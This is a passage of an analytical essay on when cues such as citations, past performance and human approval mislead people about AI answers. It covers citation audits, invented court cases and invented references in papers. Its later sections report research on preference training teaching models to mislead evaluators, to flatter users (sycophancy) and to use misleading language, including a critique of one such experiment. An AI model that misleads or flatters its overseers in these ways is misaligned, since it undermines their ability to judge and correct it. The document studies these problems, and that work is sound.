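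A vote records which answer a person liked better, not whether they believed it. Users may prefer citations because they want something to read next. They also preferred longer answers, which have more room for citations. Because nobody assigned the citations at random, the coefficients may partly reflect other qualities of the answers. Choosing an answer with an irrelevant citation is not necessarily a mistake either, since the claim beside it may still be true. Miroyan and colleagues describe the analysis as correlational and do not treat the preferred answer as the correct one.

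The near-equal coefficients suggest that most voters did not compare claims with sources. A voter who never opens a link cannot tell a supporting citation from an irrelevant one, and so should find the two about equally attractive. An equal-preference trap requires this indifference, but it also requires harm, which votes do not measure.

### How often sources support the claims

Auditors usually measure citation accuracy as the share of citations whose source supports the accompanying statement. *DeepTRACE* (2025) gives the example of an answer with seven citations, four of which support their statements, so citation accuracy is 57 per cent. It also measures thoroughness, the share of possible supporting citations that the answer includes. The answer in the example includes four of a possible ten, so thoroughness is 40 per cent.

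The largest recent audit concerns Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, split the summaries into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages failed to support 11.0 per cent of them. The cited sites were on the whole more credible than the other sites on the first page of results. But the quality of a source was largely unrelated to whether it supported the claim, so a respectable name beside a claim is little evidence that the page supports it.

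Results vary more among deep research agents, which read many web pages and write long reports. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* cites one evaluation in which citation accuracy ranged from 78 per cent for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 per cent for Claude with search. In another, based on 100 tasks from real use, the best system scored 65 per cent for citation quality. The two evaluations measured different things, so they do not indicate a trend.

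*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) found that as agents searched more deeply, the factual accuracy of their citations fell while surface measures of citation quality stayed stable. A reader who judged the reports by how their citations looked would not have noticed the decline.

These audits did not measure cue validity, which would require comparing how often claims with and without citations are correct. Their figures therefore do not show that citations no longer indicate whether a claim is correct. A claim may be true even if its citation does not support it, and most citations in AI Overviews do support the claim.

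### Invented cases in court

Courts provide the clearest examples of harm. In 2023 two New York lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court and opposing counsel questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

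Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, lists such cases in the database *AI Hallucination Cases*. He includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, and a few in which the use of AI was only alleged. The database held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and 2,334 by 23 November, when Robert (2026) interviewed him for *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Most involve people who represented themselves, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). A British list, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

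Langham (2026) counted the American cases in Charlotin's database by year and found 11 in 2023, 37 in 2024, 524 in 2025 and 668 in 2026 by late July. But the growth seems to have reversed during 2026. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to 23 November, which is a pace of about 200 for the full quarter. The latest figures will probably rise, because a case enters the database only after a court has ruled and Charlotin has found the ruling.

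Detection has probably improved since 2023, now that judges and opposing lawyers know to look for invented cases and Charlotin has automated part of his search. Better detection would raise the counts, so their fall is some evidence that people are filing fewer invented cases. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools. However, Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* shows that error rates on legal material have not fallen consistently from one GPT model to the next, so more careful lawyers may account for part of the decline. The difference matters for the trap argument because better models would make the cue valid again, whereas more checking would mean that overseers had stopped relying on it.

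Errors that are harder to notice may also be replacing invented cases. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, *A Ceaseless Struggle*, 2026). A judge can expose an invented case by searching for it, but has to read a real one to discover that a lawyer has misdescribed it. If courts miss more of these errors, the falling counts overstate the improvement.

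The recorded cases are also few compared with the about 633,000 civil cases pending in American federal courts in 2025. Charlotin himself does not consider invented citations a major problem. Nobody knows how many lawyers use AI for research and check every reference, because courts have no reason to write about them.

### Invented references in scientific papers

Changes in the rate of invented references are easier to separate from changes in detection in scientific papers, because researchers can apply one procedure to several years of publications. Zhao and colleagues searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in large scholarly databases and then in Google Scholar. Some real works fail to match because of formatting errors or gaps in the databases, so the researchers used the share of unmatched references from before language models were widely used as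 a baseline and counted only the excess as invented.

The unmatched share was stable until late 2022, rose in 2023 and climbed fastest from mid-2024. The table gives the estimates for August 2025. PubMed Central is an archive of biomedical journal articles.

| Archive | Share of references invented | Invented references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
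| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 invented references in the four archives in 2025, assuming the trend continued to the end of the year. They cannot tell from their method who or what invented any particular reference, but papers whose wording suggested heavy use of AI contained more invented ones.

Badalova and Mayr (2026) report in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* that an audit by Topaz and colleagues in *The Lancet* also found a rise in fabricated references. About one in 2,828 biomedical papers contained one in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Both audits checked every year in the same way, so better detection does not explain the increase.

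This need not conflict with the decline in the courts. The *Lancet* audit ends in February 2026 and Zhao and colleagues' data end in August 2025, both before the court counts began to fall in the second quarter of 2026. Papers can also take many months to appear, so any improvement would show up later in journals than in court filings.

Conference counts show the same trend, but partly reflect closer scrutiny. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent, EMNLP 2025. Final checks at ACL 2026 found references to non-existent works in more than 100 accepted papers. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 17 invented references in the 2026 proceedings of a computing education conference, up from three the year before, but describes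 them as relatively rare.

Automatic detectors can overstate the number of fabricated references. Badalova and Mayr tested five detectors on 104 references, 33 of which had problems. The most sensitive detector caught 32 of the 33, but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) re-examined 50 survey papers about AI by hand and found 13 fabricated references, all in four of the papers. One reference listed "The AI Guy" as its author, which suggests that nobody had read the reference list closely.

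Reviewers have caught few of these references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that at least 53 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, contained fabricated citations, although the reviewers were experts on the systems that produce such citations. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8 per cent of non-existent references pass arXiv's moderation, which is not designed to audit reference lists. They also traced bioRxiv preprints to their published versions and found that 85.3 per cent of the invented references remained. Reviewers who judged a paper's content well, as those in the earlier ICLR data seem to have done, could still have overlooked its references.

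Invented references may also look more credible than an average real one. When their listed authors matched real people, those people had published 68.8 per cent more papers than those credited in comparable real references. Once a paper has cited a non-existent work, Google Scholar may list that work, so a quick search can seem to confirm that it exists.

### Why people seldom check

A reader can often check a citation within seconds, but few people do. The Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, and *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that 1 per cent of visits to a page with an AI Overview led to a click on a source the Overview cited. The study counted a click only if the next page was one of the first three sources, so the true figure is somewhat higher. People clicked on ordinary search results in 8 per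 cent of visits with an Overview and 15 per cent of visits without one.

A citation may discourage checking. Ding and colleagues suggest that being able to check an answer makes people trust it, whether or not they check it. This trust is sensible as long as somebody else checks, since an author who expects readers to look up the sources has a reason to get them right. But a language model writes the same references whether or not anyone will look them up.

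Checking is also often not worth the time. Suppose it takes three minutes to open a page and find the relevant passage. If 11 per cent of claims are unsupported, as in AI Overviews, a check is worthwhile only when accepting an unsupported claim would waste more than about 27 minutes. Someone looking up a film's release date has little reason to click, so the low click rate is not by itself evidence that people are in a trap.

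Whether a reference is worth checking also depends on where it came from. Suppose it takes half a minute to confirm that a work exists. For a reader of arXiv papers, where 0.39 per cent of references are invented, checking saves time only if an invented reference would waste more than two hours. For an author whose chatbot invents 20 per cent of its references, the threshold is two and a half minutes. The author therefore has far more reason to check than the reader, but the reader can't tell whether the author did.

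A lawyer who files a chatbot's references without looking them up comes close to being in an ecological trap, since checking takes little effort and an invented case may harm both the client and the lawyer. Checking is harder for some people than for others. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* said their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases, and people who represent themselves may not know where to look.

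Checking that a source exists catches only invented sources. Someone has to read a real source to find out whether it supports a claim, which may take minutes for a web page and hours for a long judgment. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who used AI to revise a brief and learned from the other side that it contained fabricated quotations. The lawyer filed a corrected version the next day that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. Because the cases were real, looking them up without reading them would not have revealed the error.

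## Past successes and apparent difficulty

People judge an answer by what they know of its source, as well as by its fluency, confidence and citations. If a system has solved hard problems, they expect it to solve easier ones, and if it is good at one task, they expect it to be good at similar tasks. Both inferences usually work when the source is a person, but language models' abilities are uneven in ways that users find hard to predict. The best models are now right so often that trusting them is still frequently sensible, but a good record does not indicate which of their answers are wrong.

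### Why the inference works for people

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) describes this reasoning with a model that resembles the theory behind school tests. A person's chance of success on a task rises with their ability in the subject and falls with the task's difficulty, and harder tasks separate strong people from weak ones more sharply. Success on a hard task is therefore good evidence of ability, and failure on an easy task is good evidence against it.

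Suppose a teacher thinks a new pupil is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong pupils solve 98 per cent of easy problems and 60 per cent of hard ones, while weak pupils solve 80 and 10 per cent. If the pupil solves a hard problem, the probability that they are strong rises from 50 per cent to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.10), or 86 per cent. Solving an easy problem instead would raise it only to 55 per cent, but failing one would lower it to 9 per cent. After seeing the pupil solve a hard problem, the teacher should give them a 95 per cent chance of solving the next easy one.

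This works because people mostly agree on which tasks are hard, and because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman attributed this second pattern to a general factor of intelligence. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, add that people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few exam questions can expose the mistake.

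Language models do not necessarily fail in these ways. Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct. But even after defining a concept correctly, the models failed 40 per cent of the time when asked to produce an example. GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme and then wrote lines that did not rhyme. The models are now old, and current ones would probably do better.

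A model's performance can be uneven even within a narrow subject. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) had models predict different facts from the same dataset and found that success on one often did not carry over to another.

### How people generalise from a model's answers

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured what people conclude about a language model from one of its answers. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers gathered 18,972 of these before-and-after judgments, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard test collections.

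For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and collected more of those pairs. BERT predicted that people would revise their estimate 46 per cent of the time after a wrong answer and 32 per cent after a correct one. This greater response to failures should offer some protection against a trap.

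Some of the generalisations were badly wrong. After seeing Llama-2 answer a question about saving and spending correctly, people became more confident that it could evaluate a simple arithmetic expression, but it could not. It also correctly tracked football players swapping positions in one question but failed a nearly identical one.

Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models on how well their performance matched the confidence that BERT predicted people would have. If *b* is that confidence, a correct answer earns *b* points and a wrong one earns α(1 − *b*), where α is the weight on errors. A higher α represents a user who needs to be surer before relying on the model. GPT-4 had the best score of the eight, 0.569, for a user who needs to be 50 per cent sure. For a user who needs to be 99 per cent sure, it had the worst, 0.379, while Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored 0.392.

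The researchers conclude that larger models can induce false confidence, but the difference between GPT-4 and Alpaca is very small. For the most cautious user, α is 99, so the score is almost entirely the average doubt about wrong answers. The score implies that people would be a little over 60 per cent confident in either model's wrong answers, and GPT-4 gave fewer wrong answers. The safer conclusion is that people are no better at anticipating a strong model's errors than a weak one's.

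### Projecting human difficulty onto AI

Dreyfuss and Raux studied what happens when people assume that a model finds the same things hard as they do. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT solved 82 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for people. It failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, so a problem's difficulty for people did not predict whether ChatGPT would solve it.

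The 911 people who predicted ChatGPT's performance relied on apparent difficulty anyway. On average they gave it an 80 per cent chance of success, which was almost exactly right. But they gave it about 90 per cent on the easiest problems and 65 per cent on the hardest, so they trusted it too much on the problems they could most easily have solved themselves. A success on a hard problem also raised their estimates more than a success on an easy one, and a failure on an easy problem lowered them more than a failure on a hard one.

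A second experiment comes closer to testing for a trap, because it gave people a better option. The researchers chose an easy set of problems, on which people succeeded 78 per cent of the time and ChatGPT 66 per cent, and a harder set, on which people succeeded 23 per cent of the time and ChatGPT 66 per cent. In each of 60 rounds, participants assigned a problem to a person or to the AI and learned whether their choice had succeeded. They then made a final choice for ten problems of each type. The best policy was to assign the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI.

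Of the 59 participants who saw the AI presented in a human-like way, with a name and answers that appeared as if typed, 34 per cent assigned it both types of problem, compared with 15 per cent of the 58 who saw it presented as a "black box". The participants who gave it the easy problems preferred the worse option over an available better one, as in a severe trap. This choice made little difference to their results, since using the AI for everything would solve an average of 13.2 of the 20 final problems, compared with 14.4 under the best policy.

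Chance may also explain many of these choices. If a participant had assigned 15 easy problems to people and 15 to the AI, the AI would have done at least as well as the people about three times in ten. But chance affected both groups equally, so it is a poor explanation for the difference between them. The human-like presentation probably encouraged people to assume that a system that was better at the hard problems must also be better at the easy ones.

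The same assumption can make people reject a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expecting parents real mistakes by a chatbot that gives parenting advice. The answers were all equally useless, but some were more reasonable than others. If someone asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install it is a more reasonable mistake than a recommendation of baby food. Afterwards, 49 per cent of those who saw reasonable mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39 per cent of those who saw unreasonable ones. Most of the chatbot's answers were very useful, so people put off by the unreasonable mistakes resemble animals that avoid good habitat because it looks dangerous.

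A later experiment did not find that people react more strongly to mistakes on easy tasks than to mistakes on hard ones. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five attempts failed, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

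Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error in ten to 24 after three and 21 after five. They were 23 cents when the errors had been on easy diagrams and 25 when they had been on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The diagrams had only three to seven boxes, so the easy and hard ones may have been too similar to affect bids differently. Participants responded only weakly to the tool's record. Going from one error to five lowers the expected reward by 20 cents if the new tasks are like the old ones, but bids fell by only six. The reward also depended on the instructions participants wrote for the tool, so a fall of less than 20 cents may have been reasonable.

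### "Easy for me, so safe for it"

Current models no longer make the errors ChatGPT made on school mathematics in 2023, but they still fail some questions that people find simple. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions. One was how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another was the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

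The questions come in 136 groups, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names or layout but require the same skill. The researchers kept a group only if at least three of four people had solved the original without tools. People answered these originals correctly 90.8 per cent of the time.

The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. The researchers also calculated how often a model would answer every question in a group correctly on all four tries, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86 per cent on this measure, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92 per cent. Claude Fable 5.2, in ninth place, was right 93 per cent of the time on a single try but got only 74 per cent of groups entirely right.

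Some of this drop follows from requiring every answer to be correct. A model with an independent 97 per cent chance on every try would be right 16 times in a row only 61 per cent of the time (0.97¹⁶). The top models did much better because their errors tend to recur on the same questions. But failing one question only weakly predicted failing the others in its group. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the 18 models together made only 11 errors on the other three questions. Success on one question is therefore weaker evidence about another than it appears, even when a person can see no important difference between them.

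A question's difficulty for people was also a poor guide to its difficulty for models. Questions that all four people had solved were no easier for the models than those that only three had solved. Across 19 types of question, those that people found easier tended to be harder for models (rank correlation −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were easy for people but among the hardest tasks for models.

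This does not show that ease for people predicts model failure in ordinary use, because the researchers included only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed. To make a model fail at logic, they may have had to write questions that people also find tricky, whereas a simple picture may have been enough to make it miscount. Everyday questions are not selected this way, and most that are easy for people may be easy for models too.

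The test also does not show that people who trust models with easy questions are in a trap. The five best models were right more often than a person working alone, even on questions chosen to make models fail. Some of the people's mistakes were slips, such as leaving out a letter when listing the capital letters in a sentence.

Pictures are the most likely exception. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped little. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at length instead of briefly, the share of groups it got entirely right rose by 42 percentage points in mathematics but only 3 in vision. Many errors were also hard to spot from the answer alone. In 40 per cent of failures, the model's answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. An overseer who accepts a count without looking at the picture, because counting seems easy, could be in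 a trap if avoiding an error would be worth the minute or so it takes to look.

### What a record says about one answer

Even an accurate record of a model's past performance is a weak guide to the accuracy of a single answer. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) estimated that differences between models account for 9 per cent of the variance in the judged accuracy of answers on Arena, a website where people compare models. The scores ran from 0 to 10, with a mean of 7.5 and a standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) of 3.0.

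The variance was 9.0, the square of the standard deviation, with 0.81 between models and 8.19 within them. Someone who guesses 7.5 for every answer will typically be off by 3.0 points, compared with √8.19, or 2.9, for someone who knows which model wrote each answer and guesses that model's average. In lens model terms, the best judgments that use only the model's identity have a correlation of √0.09 = 0.3 with accuracy.

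A model's record is much more useful for predicting its average score than for predicting the score of a single answer. Among the 20 models with the most answers, mean scores ranged from 6.5 to 8.8. Over 100 answers, chance typically moves a model's average by only about 0.3 points, so the best and worst of these models are easy to tell apart. A record can therefore help an overseer choose a model. All of a model's answers come with the same record, so it cannot help the overseer choose which of them to check, and its discrimination is exactly 0.5.

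The 9 per cent figure may be too low, because a language model scored the answers and its mistakes add variation unrelated to the models' accuracy. The answers also date from 2024 and 2025. Some of the variation within models comes from the questions, which an overseer can see. But to make use of that, the overseer has to know which questions are hard for the model, and how hard a question is for people can be misleading.

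### Is a good record becoming a better guide?

Trusting a model's track record becomes less risky as models improve. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) compares a user who relies on an AI system for every task with one who knows how dependable it is on each task. The informed user does at least as well, because they can avoid the tasks where relying on it is a mistake. As such tasks become rarer, the informed user's advantage shrinks.

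The case for checking also weakens. In the earlier example, where answers were right 70 per cent of the time, a ten-minute check was worthwhile if an error would waste more than 40 minutes of work. If a model is right 97 per cent of the time and the check raises this to 99 per cent, the check is worthwhile only if an error would waste more than 500 minutes. An overseer who stops checking a model with a record of 97 per cent is usually being sensible.

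Recent models are also more consistent. Claude Fable 5.1 got 50 per cent of the groups in *Humanity's First Exam* entirely right, and Claude Fable 5.2 got 74 per cent. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8 per cent of the time on a single try, and it got four tries in a row at the same question all right 97.5 per cent of the time. For this model, one success is very good evidence that it will answer the same question correctly again.

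Models' scores on different tests also tend to be correlated. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten standard tests and found that one general factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance. This supports the inference that a model which beats others at one task will beat them at another, but not that it will do well at both. Suppose three models score 90, 95 and 99 per cent in mathematics and 60, 65 and 69 per cent, respectively, at reading pictures. They rank in the same order on both tasks, but all three are much worse with pictures.

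Evidence from agents is less encouraging. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, both as general assistants with web-browsing and file-handling tools and as customer-service agents. The researchers ran each task five times and measured consistency as the average of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of a task's runs that succeeded.

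Two agents with the same success rate can differ greatly in consistency. An agent that always succeeds at the same 90 per cent of its tasks and always fails at the rest has a consistency of 1, while one with a 90 per cent chance of success at every task has a consistency of 0.64. An overseer can learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but the second is equally likely to fail at any task. Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily over the period while consistency stayed low. The agents' stated confidence became better calibrated, but its ability to distinguish successes from failures improved only in customer service. The newest models in the study, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than the leading models in *Humanity's First Exam*, so consistency may have improved since.

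Better models can also lead people to delegate more. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that never make a mistake in arithmetic. The first can do nothing else, and the second can also do multivariable calculus but not simpler single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a user who concludes that it can do all mathematics will get wrong answers in single-variable calculus, while a user who asks the first model only for arithmetic will get none.

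Suppose a model's accuracy on a user's 100 weekly tasks rises from 80 to 95 per cent, and the user then also gives it 100 new tasks a week, where its accuracy is 80 per cent. Weekly errors rise from 20 before the improvement to 25. The 95 per cent record is accurate for the old tasks but overstates the model's accuracy on the new ones by 15 percentage points.

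## Training models on human approval

Developers train language models partly on human approval, so a model may learn to write the long or confident answers that raters favour, whether or not they are correct. The best-known experiment on this effect has serious flaws, but in several large datasets, people reward length and formatting as well as accuracy.

### How preference training works

Preference training usually has three stages.

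1. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a person chooses the better one. Developers collect many of these choices.
2. Developers fit a reward model to the choices. This is a second model that gives any answer a numerical score, called its reward, so that the answers people chose tend to score higher.
3. Developers adjust the language model to write high-scoring answers more often, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

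Training needs far more ratings than people could supply, so the reward model rates answers in their place, and its ratings reflect their habits. Developers often fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, which Miroyan and colleagues used to analyse votes on search answers. If people choose answer A over answer B two times out of three, the odds are 2 to 1, and the fitted reward of A exceeds that of B by the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69.

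RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for this kind of training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the ideal outcome of the last stage:

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^(β × reward),

where β is how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. Practical methods only approximate this. Developers can get a similar effect without the last stage by having the model write several answers and showing the user the one with the highest reward.

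### Approval without correctness

Suppose raters cannot tell whether an answer is correct, but choose a long answer over a short one two times out of three. With β = 2, training multiplies the odds of a long answer over a short one by e^(2 × 0.69) = 4. If half of the model's answers were long before training, 80 per cent are long afterwards. If 60 per cent were correct and length was unrelated to correctness, 60 per cent are still correct. But raters who compare an answer from the new model with one from the old model prefer the new one 55 per cent of the time, and long wrong answers have risen from 20 to 32 per cent of the total.

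Raters usually notice some errors, so the reward also depends partly on correctness. Suppose also that the model's answers tend to be longer when they are wrong. Of 1,000 original answers, 200 are correct and long, 400 correct and short, 300 wrong and long, and 100 wrong and short. The table shows the results of the same training with raters who differ in how well they spot errors.

| How often raters choose a correct answer over a wrong one of equal length | Correct answers after training (60% before) | Long wrong answers after training (30% before) | How often raters prefer the new model's answer |
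|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48% | 48% | 55% |
| 55% | 58% | 39% | 54% |
| 60% | 68% | 30% | 55% |
| 70% | 83% | 15% | 58% |

Approval rises by a similar amount in every row, but final accuracy ranges from 48 to 83 per cent. A developer who measured only approval could hardly tell these models apart.

Shapira and colleagues derive a general rule for when a trait spreads. When training pushes only weakly, and an answer either has the trait or lacks it,

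change in the trait's share ≈ β × *p*(1 − *p*) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it),

where *p* is the share of answers that had the trait before training. If the model always or never shows the trait, *p*(1 − *p*) is zero and nothing changes. This puts correctness at a disadvantage. A model can give almost any answer at greater length, but training can make it correct more often only on questions that it already gets right some of the time.

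Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's belief even when it is false. In their experiments, reward models often scored agreeing with the user above correcting them, and this gap in scores predicted whether training would make the language model more sycophantic. The gap can come from human raters. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views, and sometimes preferred a convincing sycophantic answer to a correct one.

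### Asphalt does not respond to mayflies

Preference training changes a model in response to raters' judgments, so relying on a cue such as length can make that cue unreliable. The model can learn to write longer answers without making them better. If raters switch to another cue, such as the number of examples, the next round of training can make that one unreliable too. This feedback is absent when mayflies mistake asphalt for water, because asphalt resembles water by accident and does not become shinier when more mayflies land on it.

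The same process can also help overseers. Raters who reliably spot errors make the next model more accurate, as in the bottom row of the table, whereas mayflies do not change a road by avoiding it.

The raters whose choices shape a model are often not the people who rely on it. A user who has learned that longer answers aren't necessarily better still gets answers shaped by raters who hadn't learned this.

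### The experiment by Wen and colleagues

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) used two tasks to test whether preference training makes wrong answers more convincing.

In the reading task, the model received a question about a long passage, chose one of two possible answers and argued for it. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens. Thirty-five evaluators, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They could consult the passage, but it was far too long to read in that time. In the programming task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem, and ten students experienced in the language had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it on their own test cases. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests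 that came with the problem, 34 on average. Evaluators earned more when they judged correctly.

The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, one using a reward model fitted to people's judgments of similar arguments and the other using a reward model fitted to votes from Arena, the website where people compare models. They had too few human judgments of programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

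| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Mistaken judgments, before and after training | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

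Approval of the model's answers rose, but their correctness hardly improved. In the paper's headline result, the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points for reading and 18.3 for programming. These rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise does not come from a change in which questions it failed.

The evaluators made at least as much effort with the trained models. They used the full three minutes on the reading task with either model, and on programs they spent slightly longer with the trained one (558 seconds, compared with 540). Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which gave the error away. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more persuasive. The trained programming model wrote tangled programs,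 so evaluators had to depend on their own few tests, which its wrong programs often passed.

In the first row of the table, evaluators choosing between two answers were wrong 58.5 per cent of the time. Tossing a coin would have been more accurate than relying on the model's argument, and every evaluator could have done that. This is the closest the experiment comes to a severe trap. In the other two conditions, better judgment would mostly have taken more time than the researchers allowed, and a time limit can force a poor choice just as a quota can.

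### Bugs in the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to extend this work and found major problems in its code. They published their critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, in ICLR's 2026 blog track.

On the reading task, the reward models scored each argument without seeing the passage, so they could judge whether it sounded convincing but not whether its answer was correct. The language model saw only the first few hundred tokens of the passage because the code cut off the rest. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged that 86 to 89 per cent of the shortened ones did not contain enough information to determine the answer. Since the model could rarely learn to be right, the main way to raise its reward was to argue better for a guess. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original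 code, the trained models each favoured one letter, A or B, and gave it about 98 per cent of the time.

They then corrected the version that used Arena votes. To give both models the full passage, they replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts. They also had the model reason before it answered, and changed the reward model's instructions. The original code had reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose and accuracy fell somewhat, but with the corrected code accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent.

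Another run used the new model and instructions but cut the passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, and Chandna and colleagues conclude that the original effect had disappeared. This result damages the original paper less than they suggest, because Wen and colleagues claimed that training raises approval without raising correctness, and a rising reward with flat accuracy fits that claim. The run also undercuts the critics' statement that the missing text entirely explains the falling accuracy. Accuracy did not fall even though the text was still missing, so the new model or the new instructions must have played a part.

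Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the other two conditions. On the programming task, they found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code. But they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the programming result.

An earlier version of the critique, posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025, includes a reply from the original authors. They say they made the reward models flawed on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long text, and that they never instructed or rewarded the model to deceive anyone. They add that cutting off long inputs is common in popular training software, though the leading laboratories may have the computing power to avoid it. They stand by their claim that the deception was unintended,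 but accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

The reply is reasonable about hurried raters, but it does not justify hiding most of the passage from the language model, which made it almost impossible for the model to learn to answer correctly. The paper also presented its method as standard practice and did not mention either restriction. Chandna and colleagues point out that the earlier studies on which the paper based its reward gave judges other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

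The reading results therefore show how a model can become more persuasive when it has little chance of becoming more accurate, but they are poor evidence that ordinary preference training has this effect. The programming result is less affected by this problem, but it is based on only ten students and only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.049). All the models were small and are now old.

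### Evidence that does not depend on that experiment

Chandna and colleagues agree that, in theory, training on human feedback clearly creates an incentive to mislead people. They say this has happened in real products that learned from users' feedback, but they distinguish users' feedback from that of hired annotators, which Wen and colleagues meant to study.

In a related case, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT model that flattered its users and agreed with them too much (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, *Feedback Forensics*, 2025). According to Shapira and colleagues, public accounts attribute such regressions to training that gave too much weight to short-term approval. If this was an ecological trap, it was short-lived, because people noticed the flattery and OpenAI reversed the change.

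*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after preference training. Afterwards, evaluators gave the top satisfaction rating to more than 80 per cent of its answers, an increase of 48 per cent. In one set of test conversations, the model also used much more misleading language, including empty rhetoric, unverified claims and literally true statements that give a false impression. The comparison did not measure whether anyone made a worse decision as a result.

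### What raters reward

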